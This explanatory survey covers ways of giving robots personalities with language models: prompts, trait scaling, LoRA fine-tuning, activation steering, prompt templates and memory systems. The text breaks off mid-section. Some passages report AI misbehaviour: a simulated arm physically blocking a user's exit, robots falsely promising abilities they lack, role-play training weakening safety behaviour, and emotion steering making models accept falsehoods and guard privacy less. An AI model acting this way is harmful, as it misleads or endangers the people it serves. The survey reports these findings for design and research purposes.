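# Giving robots a personality with language models: methods, consistency and safety

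## What a robot personality is and where a language model comes in

A robot personality is a pattern of behaviour that makes a robot seem, for example, cheerful, blunt or cautious from one situation to the next. Researchers have built such patterns into robots for at least twenty years, mostly by writing the robot's lines in advance and setting its gestures by hand. In the last few years, many have used a large language model (LLM) for part of this work. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that continues or answers text. The designers describe a character in words, and the model generates speech, and sometimes selects actions, to match the description.

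Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Character Generation and Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction with Personality Shaping*, tried this with a robot arm that works as a kitchen assistant. They gave the arm several characters and put each through the same scenes with its owner, a student named Ella. In one scene, Ella nervously leaves for an exam, forgetting her student ID, and says she'll be back by dinner time. Adam (calm, structured, efficient) hands her the card and mentions that dinner is steak. Caleb (mean, humorous, caring) blocks the door with its arm, announces an "ID check", and says that only successful test-takers will get steak. Ella is embarrassed but relieved by Adam's response, and frightened and then amused by Caleb's.

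The body, the job and Ella's words are the same in both scenes. The description of the character differs, and with it the arm's movement as well as its speech. (All of this ran in simulation and one of the researchers played Ella, so her reactions tell us little about how a real student would take a robot arm across the doorway.)

### Persona, personality and perceived personality

Tang and colleagues wrote a persona for Caleb, which is the character that designers specify for the model, including details such as a name, a role, traits and a manner of speaking. Caleb's personality is how the arm then behaves during the exam morning, the dinner and other situations, and it may not match the persona. Perceived personality is the set of traits that people attribute to the robot after meeting it.

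Luo, Ogawa and colleagues (2022) define the middle term more formally in *Towards a Personality AI for Robots*. In their definition, a robot has a personality if its computation and behaviour show characteristic patterns that differ from those of other robots in the same context and also vary from one context to another. A robot that tells jokes at both a party and a funeral has a fixed habit but not a personality, because its behaviour does not change with the context.

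Researchers use the terms loosely. *PACE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines a persona as the traits, values and communicative styles that a robot exhibits, which covers both the specification and the behaviour. The two are worth separating because a persona can produce impressions that nobody specified. *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025) tested an agreeable and a non-agreeable persona in a drawing game on NICO, a physical humanoid robot. The 63 participants rated the agreeable robot higher on agreeableness, at 4.70 against 2.70 on a test whose standard scale runs from 1 to 7. They also rated it more emotionally stable, at 5.33 against 3.45, although the designers had intended to vary only agreeableness.

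The personality people perceive in a robot depends on more than its persona. In *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions*, Robert, Alahmad and colleagues (2020) reviewed 84 studies and found that researchers had varied the robot's behaviour, its appearance, its role, and whether it was in the room or on a screen. The observer's own personality can also affect the impression. In one of these studies, people who were more open to experience rated the robot as less agreeable and less extraverted. For *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 27 experts in human-robot interaction, and the groups gave low agreement to the claim that users can accurately recognise a robot's personality. One group thought that users recognise only extreme personalities, such as a neurotic Roomba.

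### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Researchers usually describe robot personality with the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists developed to describe people. More than 89% of the articles that Robert and colleagues reviewed measured at least one of them. The traits came from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together. For example, people rated as talkative also tend to be rated as outgoing, so one underlying trait can represent both. The robot behaviours below are illustrations from Tang and colleagues, not observations of real robots.

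| Trait | In a person | A robot at the high end | A robot at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Imaginative, curious | Suggests a new game when its user looks upset | Keeps to familiar routines |
| Conscientiousness | Careful, deliberate | Sets reminders and tidies up | Forgets tasks |
| Extraversion | Outgoing, talkative | Opens with a cheerful greeting | Rarely starts an exchange and answers briefly |
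| Agreeableness | Cooperative, friendly | Makes an upset user a cup of tea | Puts its own tasks first |
| Neuroticism | Easily upset, insecure | Overreacts to minor disturbances | Stays calm under stress |

Many studies report emotional stability in place of neuroticism, which is the same scale read from the other end.

The Big Five describes human personality, and whether it also fits machines is an open question. Luo and colleagues see little justification for assuming that it does, except perhaps for androids built to be as human-like as possible. They point to work on speech-based assistants that found ten dimensions instead of five. Researchers still use the Big Five, partly because there is no alternative designed for robots.

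Trait scores come from questionnaires, a few of which recur throughout this literature. The Big Five Inventory asks for agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale and turns the answers into five trait scores. *Why Robots Should Be Social* used it on the human participants in a robot experiment. The IPIP-NEO is a longer test built from the International Personality Item Pool, a public stock of test statements. The version that *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) cites has 120 items and covers thirty facets, which are narrower traits within the five. The same pool supplies shorter tests, such as the 50-item test that *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used to score 406 fictional characters. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) has only two items per trait, so it is coarse, but a participant can complete it within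 a minute or so of leaving the robot. Becker and colleagues used it to collect their ratings of NICO.

The same personality questionnaire can measure different things. A participant may fill it in about herself or about the robot, and researchers also give it to language models and score their answers. A model's high agreeableness score reflects its answers to the test and does not by itself show how a robot running on that model will behave in a kitchen.

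### One turn through the robot

Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, lists the language parts of a conventional social robot. Speech recognition turns sound into text, intent classification matches the text to a request the robot can handle, dialogue management picks a response, and speech synthesis speaks it. A language model can take over the two middle steps. The following example shows one conversational turn on Ameca, the expressive humanoid on which Li and colleagues tested their system, and the points where a persona can be introduced.

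1. Before the conversation, the software loads a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user speaks. This is the main way in for a persona. Designers usually write it themselves; Li and colleagues had the robot interview its user for about four and a half minutes and compiled the persona from the answers. (A persona can also enter through further training of the model or through changes to its internal activity, which come up in the next section.)
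2. Microphones in Ameca's ears pick up the user's words and a speech-to-text service transcribes them. The persona has no part in this step. The software suspends recognition while the robot is talking, since otherwise Ameca would transcribe itself and answer its own remarks.
3. The model receives the transcript along with the system prompt. Designers can add other text here, such as memories of earlier meetings or a current mood, and each addition is another place to put character.
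4. The model produces a reply, and the robot starts speaking before the reply is complete, to cut the delay. The persona shows in the choice of words and in what the robot brings up.
5. A speech synthesiser voices the text. The designers' choice of voice, pitch and speed can carry the persona or work against it.
6. A second, smaller model labels the emotion in the reply. The label selects a facial animation from a fixed library that covers seven emotion categories, and the software blends the animation with the lip movements.

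Li and colleagues write that the persona also governs the face, so that a highly conscientious character makes more measured movements. But their mechanism infers the emotion from the conversation, so much of the persona's effect on the face is probably indirect, through the words.

A robot that handles objects also needs a planner, which decides which actions to take and in what order, and a low-level controller, which turns each action into motor commands and can limit speed, force and position. In the simulated kitchen, the language model itself chose from the arm's available actions, taking the persona into account, which is how Caleb's joke became a movement of the arm.

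Designers can also keep a persona out of a stage. In the drawing game, participants had 30 seconds to sketch an object while NICO commented and tried to guess it. A separate image-recognition network identified the five most likely objects and passed them to the language model, which worded the guesses and remarks in character. When time ran out, the robot's last guess was the network's top choice. The persona could therefore change how the robot talked about a sketch, but not how accurately the network recognised it. The gestures also bypassed the language model. Becker and colleagues set them by hand for each persona, so that after a wrong guess the agreeable robot frowned and moved its head from side to side, while the non-agreeable one covered its face with its hands and looked angry.

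### Robot character before language models

Most robot personalities used to be set by hand in this way. Atuhurra lists the usual controls as word choice, speed and the frequency of gestures. Luo and colleagues describe a system that gave the robot dog AIBO two hard-coded configurations, extroverted and introverted. Most of the specialised models they survey offer only a high and a low setting for a trait. For *Designing Gestures of Robots in Specific Fields for Different Perceived Personality Traits*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote a script for robots in jobs such as shopping reception and security, designed gestures to go with the lines, and tested the results on people by video.

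The robots in these experiments were often less autonomous than they appeared. Robert and colleagues counted 24 studies (using the Wizard of Oz method) in which a hidden person operated the robot, and ten in which the robot reacted by itself. In another six, the robot gave every participant the same pre-programmed responses. So robots could answer unexpected questions in character before language models, when a hidden person was operating them.

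A robot can seem to have a character without conversing fluently. Panasonic's Nicobo, on sale since 2023, is a 1.5-kilogram ball of knitted fabric with eyes, a nose and a short tail. It speaks simple baby talk, talks in its sleep and breaks wind, and whether it responds to its owner depends on its simulated mood. Panasonic has sold more than 10,000 of them. The baby talk came from a Professor Okada, who reasoned that owners would expect a robot that spoke perfect Japanese to understand them, whereas babble, like a dog's bark, leaves them wondering what it wants. The engineers made Nicobo's movements unsteady because a device that reacts in exactly the same way each time doesn't seem alive.

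One Nicobo owner, whose children had left home, describes the robot as a third child and enjoys the fact that it welcomes her back only when it feels like it. She was speaking at an event for owners, some of whom had crossed Japan at their own expense to attend, so her account doesn't show how the average buyer sees the robot. Still, it shows how much personality people can perceive in very little behaviour. Panasonic now plans to add a language model to Nicobo, but the project leader, Masuda Yōichirō, intends to keep it at the level of a two-year-old.

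### What the language model changed

A language model lets a robot speak in character without a script or a hidden operator. In the NICO study, participants could chat freely with the robot after each of twelve rounds, and the model fitted its remarks to whatever they had drawn or said. A language model also makes the character easy to change. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), the robot always opened by asking how the participant's day was going. A short persona then made it reserved, while an expanded one with fictional experiences made it forthcoming about itself. With the old method, someone would have had to write the lines for both versions by hand.

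The drawback is that the designers no longer know what the robot will say. They can read every line of a script before anyone meets the robot, but with a language model they can only test a sample of conversations and hope it is representative. Becker and colleagues conclude that their model conveyed its personality consistently, and the ratings support that for a single session. But their participants spent about 15 minutes with the robot and filled in the questionnaire once, so the study provides little evidence about persona drift, in which a model's behaviour unintentionally moves away from its persona as an interaction goes on.

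A robot that talks well sounds as if it can do, see and remember more than it can. Nicobo's designers avoided this by having it babble. Designers who want a robot to converse need another way to keep it from implying abilities it lacks. Ashok and colleagues examined ten recent studies of language-model robots and found that nine specified an identity in the prompt, but none told the model what the robot's body and sensors could and couldn't do.

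When the model also selects actions, the uncertainty extends to the robot's movements. Tang and colleagues enabled their kitchen arm to brew drinks, fetch ingredients, pick up and place objects, and perform motions such as dancing. The actions they describe don't include barring the door to a nervous student. The model produced that behavior by combining the arm's ability to extend with a persona that liked to tease, both of which the designers had supplied.

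## Setting the personality by prompt, fine-tuning or steering

The arm that barred Ella's way got its character from a written description, the method most robot designers use. Conditioning a model means making it behave according to a persona, and there are three common ways to do it. Prompting puts the description into the text the model receives. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers have tried prompting on many physical robots, but the fine-tuning and steering results below come from text-only experiments.

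### Describing the character

Designers can write a persona prompt in an afternoon, change it in a minute and use it with almost any model, including models they can only reach over the internet. The software has to send the prompt with every request, so a very long one leaves less room for the conversation and may slow the robot down a little.

In an early example, Wang, Reisert and colleagues (2024, *Ain't Misbehavin'*) wrote a "character card" for Haru, a physical tabletop robot with screens for eyes. The card was written for Llama 2, an open model from Meta that ran on a desktop computer. It began with a persona that described Haru's appearance, its energetic and youthful manner, and its likes and dislikes. Haru loves electricity, wants to learn about humans, and is afraid of water and magnets. The card then gave five short example conversations, each with at most five turns, that together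 covered all of Haru's emotions. These were mainly meant to show the model where to put emojis, which the software turned into movements.

Twelve people then had three conversations each with the robot. Wang and colleagues thought that the model sounded like Haru, since it was enthusiastic, used emojis and kept most of its replies short. But at times it talked enthusiastically about magnets, although the card explicitly stated Haru's fear of them. A likely reason, which they didn't test, is that enthusiasm is relevant to every reply and all five examples could show it, whereas the fear only matters when somebody mentions magnets.

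The model also made errors that had little to do with character. Across 396 turns, the paper's error table lists 15 in which the model repeated its previous line, 15 in which it invented something (such as wishing a person a happy birthday for no reason), 12 in which it wrote the human's reply as well as its own, and two ethical violations. That makes 44 turns, or 11%, but the paper's text reports only 11 turns with these errors, or 3%, and doesn't explain the difference. Llama 2 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, anyone who writes a character card should test its facts separately from its tone, since Haru's tone came through much better than its facts.

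### Turning a trait up or down

A character card offers no obvious way to make Haru slightly less energetic. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) developed a method for adjusting traits by degree. They started with adjectives that earlier research had tied to the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion. A psychometrician filled the gaps, bringing the total to 104. They put a qualifier such as "a bit", "very" or "extremely" in front of each adjective, so that a designer can request a trait at any of nine levels.

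*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reuses the method and gives the sentence pattern. A prompt for very high extraversion starts with "I'm extremely talkative, extremely energetic" and continues with the other adjectives for that end of the trait. For a mildly extraverted character, the designer would replace each "extremely" with "a bit".

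To see whether the levels took effect, Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which scores each trait from 1 to 5. For 11 of the 12 models, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with rank correlations averaging at least 0.80 (1 would mean a perfectly matching order). The models differed much more in how far the scores moved between the lowest and highest settings. Out of a possible 4 points, the average gap was 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and 0.78 for the small Mistral 7B Instruct. This difference matters to designers who want to run a small model on the robot itself, though newer small models may well do better.

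Setting all five traits at once was harder. When the prompt targeted only agreeableness, the small Flan-PaLM 8B's score rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. When the prompt set the other four traits as well, the score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. The best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. Setting all five traits is the more relevant test for robots, because a character worth building almost always combines several traits.

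The adjectives affected the models' writing as well as their test answers. Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model of each family write social media posts in character and rated the posts with a separate text-analysis tool. The ratings again followed the requested levels, with average correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 depending on the model. But the posts also contained things nobody had requested, such as conservative political views when Flan-PaLM 540B was set to extremely low openness. A designer who chooses low openness so that a robot keeps to familiar routines might also get a robot that expresses political opinions.

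Prompts often fail to produce middle levels of a trait. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) gave four models a trait score and a description of the trait, and had them answer questions in character. When the prompt specified a middle score, the answer often read as high or low, usually in whichever direction the model already leaned. The models mostly leaned towards high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Most of them wrote calm characters even when the prompt specified anxious ones, and nearly half of the texts that should have dealt with neuroticism showed no detectable sign of it. The researchers used a language model to detect the traits, and it agreed with human raters least often on neuroticism, so part of this failure may be detection error. They conclude that designers should specify a trait simply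 as high or low.

This result and the nine-level result can both hold, because scores can come out in the right order on average over thousands of answers while any single reply at a middle level still sounds like one of the extremes. A person talking to a robot hears single replies. The models in both studies are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact biases will have changed, but a nervous or grumpy robot should still be harder to make than a cheerful one.

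### Eight components for a robot's prompt

Trait adjectives describe a robot's character but not its body. Ashok and colleagues argue that a robot's prompt has to cover much more than character, and they propose eight components drawn from their review of ten studies on social robots such as Pepper, Nao, Furhat and Ameca.

| Component | What it specifies | Studies that included it |
|---|---|---|
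| Identity | The robot's persona and social role | 9 of 10 |
| Capability boundary | What the robot can sense, do, remember and look up, and what it can't | 0 |
| Transparency | Whether and how the robot discloses that it is artificial and where its limits are | 0 |
| Task | The main thing the conversation should achieve | 6 |
| Expectation and failure protocol | What to do when the robot is unsure, lacks information or loses the thread | 5 |
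| Privacy | Limits on collecting, storing and using personal data | 2 |
| User adaptation | How to adjust to the user's age, language or cognitive ability | 3 |
| Ethical red lines | Which harmful, biased, unsafe or illegal replies to rule out | 3 |

None of the ten prompts had the robot disclose that a language model was producing its replies. The sample is small and Ashok and colleagues picked it by hand, so the other counts may not hold for the whole field. A team could also have informed its participants another way, such as on a consent form. The privacy count is harder to excuse, because several of the robots stored conversation histories or kept user profiles.

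At the workshop that Ashok and colleagues held, the 27 experts worked in three groups. Each group filled in one joint survey of 12 statements, so there are only three sets of ratings. The groups agreed most strongly about the risks that the model invents things, manipulates people and deceives them. They were sceptical that a language model can generate emotions in real time. One group accepted that robots can be given personas but left open whether they should be. Two groups thought that a lasting identity depends more on memory than on the prompt. The groups differed over deception, which one considered part of a robot's design, while another wanted more care with vulnerable users.

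The experts worried most about matters that the ten prompts mostly left out. That is a good reason to include them, but it isn't evidence that doing so works. Ashok and colleagues have published two complete sample prompts, a demo and the code, and they offer the template to help people design and report on robots. They haven't tested it against a shorter prompt, and they leave comparisons across different robots to future work.

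Here is how the eight components might look for an invented hospital guide robot called Dot.

> IDENTITY: You are Dot, a guide robot in the entrance hall of a hospital. You are warm, unhurried and a little dry. You speak in short sentences.
>
> CAPABILITY BOUNDARY: You have wheels, a microphone, a loudspeaker and an obstacle sensor. You have no arms and no camera. You can drive only on the ground floor and cannot use the lifts. You have no access to patient records, appointments or the internet. You do not remember earlier conversations.
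>
> TRANSPARENCY: At the start, say that you are a robot and that a language model writes your replies, which can be wrong.
>
> TASK: Find out where the visitor wants to go. Lead them there if it is on the ground floor. Otherwise, give directions from the map below.
>
> EXPECTATION AND FAILURE PROTOCOL: If you did not understand, say so and ask once more. If that fails, or if the place is not on the map, send the visitor to the reception desk. Never guess a room.
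>
> PRIVACY: Do not ask for names, dates of birth or diagnoses. If a visitor mentions an illness, do not repeat it aloud.
>
> USER ADAPTATION: Many visitors are old, ill or worried. Use everyday words, give one direction at a time and offer the step-free route.
>
> ETHICAL RED LINES: Give no medical advice and do not comment on symptoms or medicines. If someone needs urgent help, direct them to the nearest member of staff at once.

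Suppose that Dot's designers leave out the capability boundary, as all ten teams did, and also don't mention the ground floor in the task. A visitor asks Dot to carry her bag up to cardiology on the third floor. The persona is warm and the task is to get people where they want to go, so "Of course, follow me" is a fitting reply, but Dot has no arm to carry the bag and can't get upstairs. Or the visitor asks whether Dot can see her husband, who is wearing a blue coat. The model can easily answer as a helpful person would after looking around the hall, although Dot has no camera.

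The remaining components don't prevent either mistake. Carrying a bag isn't unethical, so the red lines don't apply. The failure protocol covers cases where Dot lacks information, but nothing in the prompt indicates that any is missing. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who have arms and eyes and can take the lift, so unless instructed otherwise, a model will tend to reply as if the same were true of Dot. A friendly persona probably makes this worse, because "yes" is the friendlier answer.

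The capability boundary is also the component that designers can't copy from one robot to the next. Dot's warmth and dry humour would work just as well on a robot with arms, but its list of abilities would be wrong. Writing the limits down makes false promises less likely but doesn't rule them out, as Haru's magnets show. If a false promise could make the robot move, its planner or low-level controller should also reject the action.

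### Training the character in

Fine-tuning sets the personality with examples instead of a description. Designers collect text written in character and train the model on it, adjusting its weights to make such text more probable. In principle, the character should then stay more consistent over a long conversation, because it no longer depends on a paragraph at the start.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, that act as a correction:

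output = W₀x + (α / r) · BAx

Here x is the input to that part of the model, r is the width of the thin matrices and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, tested whether personality tuning improves on prompting. They chose two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, because small models are more practical for social agents with limited computing power. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator instead of the Big Five. It sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions, such as introverted or extraverted. Psychologists have criticised its reliability and validity, but either-or labels are easier to score.

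The training data consisted mostly of forum posts by 8,675 people, labelled with each author's type. Krabbe and Shi added everyday dialogues labelled by a classifier. The dialogues made up 13% of the full set of about 582,000 items. They tuned each model twice, with r = 16 and r = 32, and compared both versions with the untuned original.

Each version generated 225 conversations between pairs of characters in three scenarios. In the first, two colleagues discuss who should lead the next team meeting. In the second, two first responders plan how to distribute medical goods after a disaster. In the third, two neighbours meet in a supermarket during a mask mandate, and only one is wearing a mask. Every version received the speaker's personality type in its prompt, so the comparison is between prompting alone and prompting plus fine-tuning.

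Three other language models then read the conversations and inferred each speaker's type. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures how well the inferred types matched the intended ones. A perfect match would score 1 and random guessing about 0.5.

| Model | Team meeting | Disaster relief | Mask dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, prompt only | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.681 |
| Ministral, tuned (r = 16) | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.605 |
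| Ministral, tuned (r = 32) | 0.555 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 0.678 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Qwen, tuned (r = 16) | 0.573 | 0.618 | 0.628 |
| Qwen, tuned (r = 32) | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.617 |

The versions without fine-tuning did better in every scenario, but they weren't especially good. Introversion versus extraversion ought to be among the easiest distinctions to hear in a conversation, yet with a prompt alone Ministral scored 0.595 and Qwen 0.530. The tuned versions all scored below 0.5.

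This evidence depends on the judges, who often disagreed. Krabbe and Shi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. No model reached 0.8 on any of the four distinctions. On sensing against intuition (roughly, attention to concrete facts or to abstract possibilities), agreement was only between 0.02 and 0.16. In one conversation, a speaker says that six months ago she wouldn't have believed that everyone would have to wear masks. Two judges took this as a sign of intuition because it is hypothetical, and the third as a sign of sensing because it is about the present.

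The training data may also be a cause. People don't talk in meetings the way they post on forums, and some of the forum style seems to have carried over. One character tells another to stop making excuses and then signs off with "Love you lots!" The tuning did slightly increase how often Qwen wrote in English, from 88% of its conversations (most of the rest was in Chinese) to about 92%.

With better data, fine-tuning can give a better result than prompting, but the gain is modest for the effort. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study, BIG5-CHAT, that compared the methods by the average gap between a model's high-trait and low-trait scores. The gap was 2.6 points for prompting, 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.9 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

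Fine-tuning a personality requires a large amount of suitable text and either the model's weights or a vendor that offers tuning as a service. Designers also have to train again whenever they want to change the character or move to a newer model. Role-play training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Three of the ten robot studies that Ashok and colleagues reviewed used fine-tuned models, but for understanding children's intentions, timing turns in a conversation and holding conversations over several sessions. Those tasks have clearer right answers than a personality does, which makes the training data easier to collect and the result easier to check.

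### Adding a direction to the model's activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Steering relies on the finding that a trait such as extraversion corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these activations.

To find the direction, researchers run the model on two sets of text, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite or its absence. They record the activations at some layer, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

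d = (μ_high − μ_low) / ‖μ_high − μ_low‖

μ_high is the average activation with the trait and μ_low is the average without it. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. While the model is generating a reply, the software then adds a multiple of d to the activation h at that layer:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it, and the effect grows as α moves further from zero. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and talkative text averaged (3, 1) and quiet text (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so d is (1, 0). With α = 4, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (6, 5), and with α = −4 it becomes (−2, 5). The later layers use the altered numbers, which makes the reply more talkative when α = 4 and less talkative when α = −4.

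In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a version of this method called persona vectors, using traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers use these vectors to monitor a model's personality as well as to change it. For monitoring, the software measures how far the activation points along the vector's direction, without changing the activation. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores each reply this way, alongside a rating from a second language model and a record of the model's decisions in the game. Researchers have used a similar direction, the Assistant Axis, to track how far a model has moved from its default assistant character.

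Bhandari and colleagues applied the basic recipe to the Big Five on five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. They also projected the five trait directions into a smaller shared space to remove noise, and chose the layers partly by testing which ones responded most to the current prompt. On Llama 3 8B, extraversion scored 2.7 out of 5 without steering, 4.5 when steered up and 1.5 when steered down. The gap between high and low averaged 2.64 over all five traits, about the same as the 2.6 for prompting in BIG5-CHAT. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored their models differently.

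Bhandari and colleagues aimed for the strongest setting of α that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5, but steering still had side effects. For Llama 3 8B, lowering conscientiousness reduced fluency from 4.7 to 3.4, and raising neuroticism reduced it from 4.3 to 3.4. They also tested the steered model on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of harder reasoning questions. On MMLU, the largest drop in accuracy was about 2 points, from 69.3% to 67.1%. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 84% to 78% when they raised extraversion or lowered openness. Steering agreeableness in either direction did not reduce accuracy on that test.

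Bhandari and colleagues describe these as small fluctuations. The more outgoing model gave six more wrong answers in every hundred, which seems noticeable, though with 500 questions some of the drop could be chance. They ran the tests at α = 4, but their experiments used values up to 12, so the losses may be larger where a model needs stronger steering.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, got worse results with the method of Chen and colleagues. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from the Big Five traits to pirates and Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a simple prompt 87.9. For stock characters such as pirates and artists, steering scored 67.1 and the prompt 88.7, and for public figures the scores were 51.4 and 89.1. The steered model often performed the trait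 instead of answering the question. Averaged over all trials, the relevance of its replies dropped to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompted models, and coherence dropped from about 88 to 49.3.

Steering strength probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the trait grew stronger up to a low or moderate coefficient and then faded, while relevance and coherence declined from the start. The distance between the two sets of activations barely correlated with how well steering worked (−0.045), so designers have to test each vector to find out which behaviours respond.

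They attribute the failures to the fact that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life, and playing a pirate requires the right vocabulary. "Doctor" was among the behaviours where steering fell furthest behind the prompt, by somewhere between 40 and 60 points. For Dot, this suggests that a steering vector might supply the warmth, but the prompt still has to include the map, the visiting rules and the fact that Dot can't use the lift.

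In return, steering gives finer control over intensity. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and vectors on four models, and found prompting the most reliable but hard to adjust by degrees. Changing α adjusts a vector's strength continuously. In the paper's detailed results, which cover emotions rather than personality traits, the effect of a vector depended heavily on where it was added. Adding a vector at every layer at high strength produced the intended emotion in 92% of open-ended replies, but fluency fell to 2.4 out of 5. Adding one at only two middle layers kept fluency at 4.3 and produced the emotion in about 75% of replies. Prompting with examples achieved 87% with a fluency of 4.6, so the vectors had no clear advantage on this measure.

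Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested how giving a model an emotion affects its other behavior. Joy made models more likely to accept false statements and less careful about privacy. Anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak information. A designer who makes a companion robot more joyful would probably not think to test whether it had become worse at protecting private information.

Combining traits is also difficult, which matters for robots because a calm, structured and efficient character like Adam needs at least two or three at once. The obvious method is to add several vectors together, but *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that they often interfere with each other and degrade the output. Studies disagree on whether this interference is unavoidable. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found directions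 for the five traits that were nearly at right angles to each other, so changing one should barely affect the rest. Bhandari and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions account for over 90% of the variation among their five directions, so some of the traits must move together. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reviews further studies on both sides. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers compute the directions, since a regression on trait scores and a difference of averages can give different vectors.

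*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that steering vectors could shift a model's answers to a personality questionnaire, but that additional context in the prompt easily overrode them. A robot's prompt contains a task, a map, a list of rules and everything the visitor has said so far, so a vector that works on a questionnaire item alone may have little effect on a robot in a hospital. None of these studies tested steering on a robot.

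Finally, steering requires software that can read and change the model's activations while it runs. Designers can do this with open models such as Llama or Qwen on their own computers, but not through the usual online services of companies that keep their weights private. Seven of the ten robot studies in Ashok and colleagues' review used versions of OpenAI's GPT models whose weights were never public, so those teams could not have used steering. Haru's team could have, because its Llama 2 ran locally, but running it took a desktop computer with two powerful graphics cards alongside the tabletop robot.

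## Adding memory, emotion and motives

A prompt, further training and a steering vector can each make a robot warm or grumpy, but none of them records what happens to the robot later. A language model is stateless, meaning it produces each reply from the text it receives and retains nothing afterwards. If a visitor shouts at Dot, the invented hospital guide, Dot will greet the next visitor as if nothing had happened, unless the software includes a record of the shouting in its next request to the model.

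Within one conversation, the usual way to keep track of what has happened is to send the model the whole transcript with every turn. This stops working when the transcript becomes too long for the model, or when the user comes back a week later. Some designers therefore add modules that keep information between turns, such as memories, a current emotion or a set of needs. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, argues for adding memory because the agents have nothing internal to anchor their state and tend to choose actions that make sense at the moment but lead away from the overall goal. Robot characters also need memory because much of a person's character shows in how they react to past events, for example in whether they hold a grudge or get over it.

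### Mobi and its state

Mobi, a physical robot from National Taiwan University with two arms on a mobile base, has one of the more complete systems of this kind. *Development of a Visual Perception System on a Dual-Arm Mobile Robot* describes how it uses one camera to watch the user's expression and another to watch what its hands are grasping. In *Implementation of Engagement Detection for Human–Robot Interaction in Complex Environments*, Mobi worked as a shop assistant, a job that needs little personality. The software monitored how engaged each customer seemed, greeted those who scored above a threshold, and passed their questions to Dialogflow, a service that matches requests to prepared responses. Mobi then led the customer to the product.

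Lo, Huang and Lo (2025), in *LLM-based robot personality simulation and cognitive system*, gave Mobi a character by placing GPT-4 inside a larger framework. Around the model they added emotion, motivation, visual attention, and both short-term and long-term memory. They organised these parts as a state-space model, a standard tool of control engineering. Its general form is:

x[k] = f(x[k − 1], u[k])

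y[k] = g(x[k], u[k])

Here k counts the turns, u is what the robot sees and hears in a turn, x is its internal state, and y is what it says or does. The function f computes the new state from the old state and the latest input, and g computes the response from the state and the input.

A toy version with a single state variable, irritation, shows what this adds. Suppose irritation halves every turn and an insult adds 1. Irritation is then 1 right after the insult, 0.5 one turn later and about 0.13 three turns after the insult. If someone asks where the café is, the robot answers curtly at first but answers the same question normally a few turns later.

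In a robot like Mobi, a language model does part of this work, so nobody can write f and g as neat formulas. The designers can still read the state after every turn. If the robot is unexpectedly rude, they can check whether its irritation was high or the model worded the reply badly. This is difficult to check when the robot's whole character is described by a paragraph in a prompt.

Lo and colleagues built Mobi's persona from three components. The first is Raymond Cattell's sixteen personality factors, which are older and finer-grained than the Big Five and include warmth, dominance and vigilance. The second is George Kelly's role construct repertory, a method for finding the distinctions a person uses to sort other people. Usually, someone thinks of three people they know and says how two of them are alike and different from the third. One person might say that the two keep their promises,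 and another that they are fun. The third component is a set of preferences.

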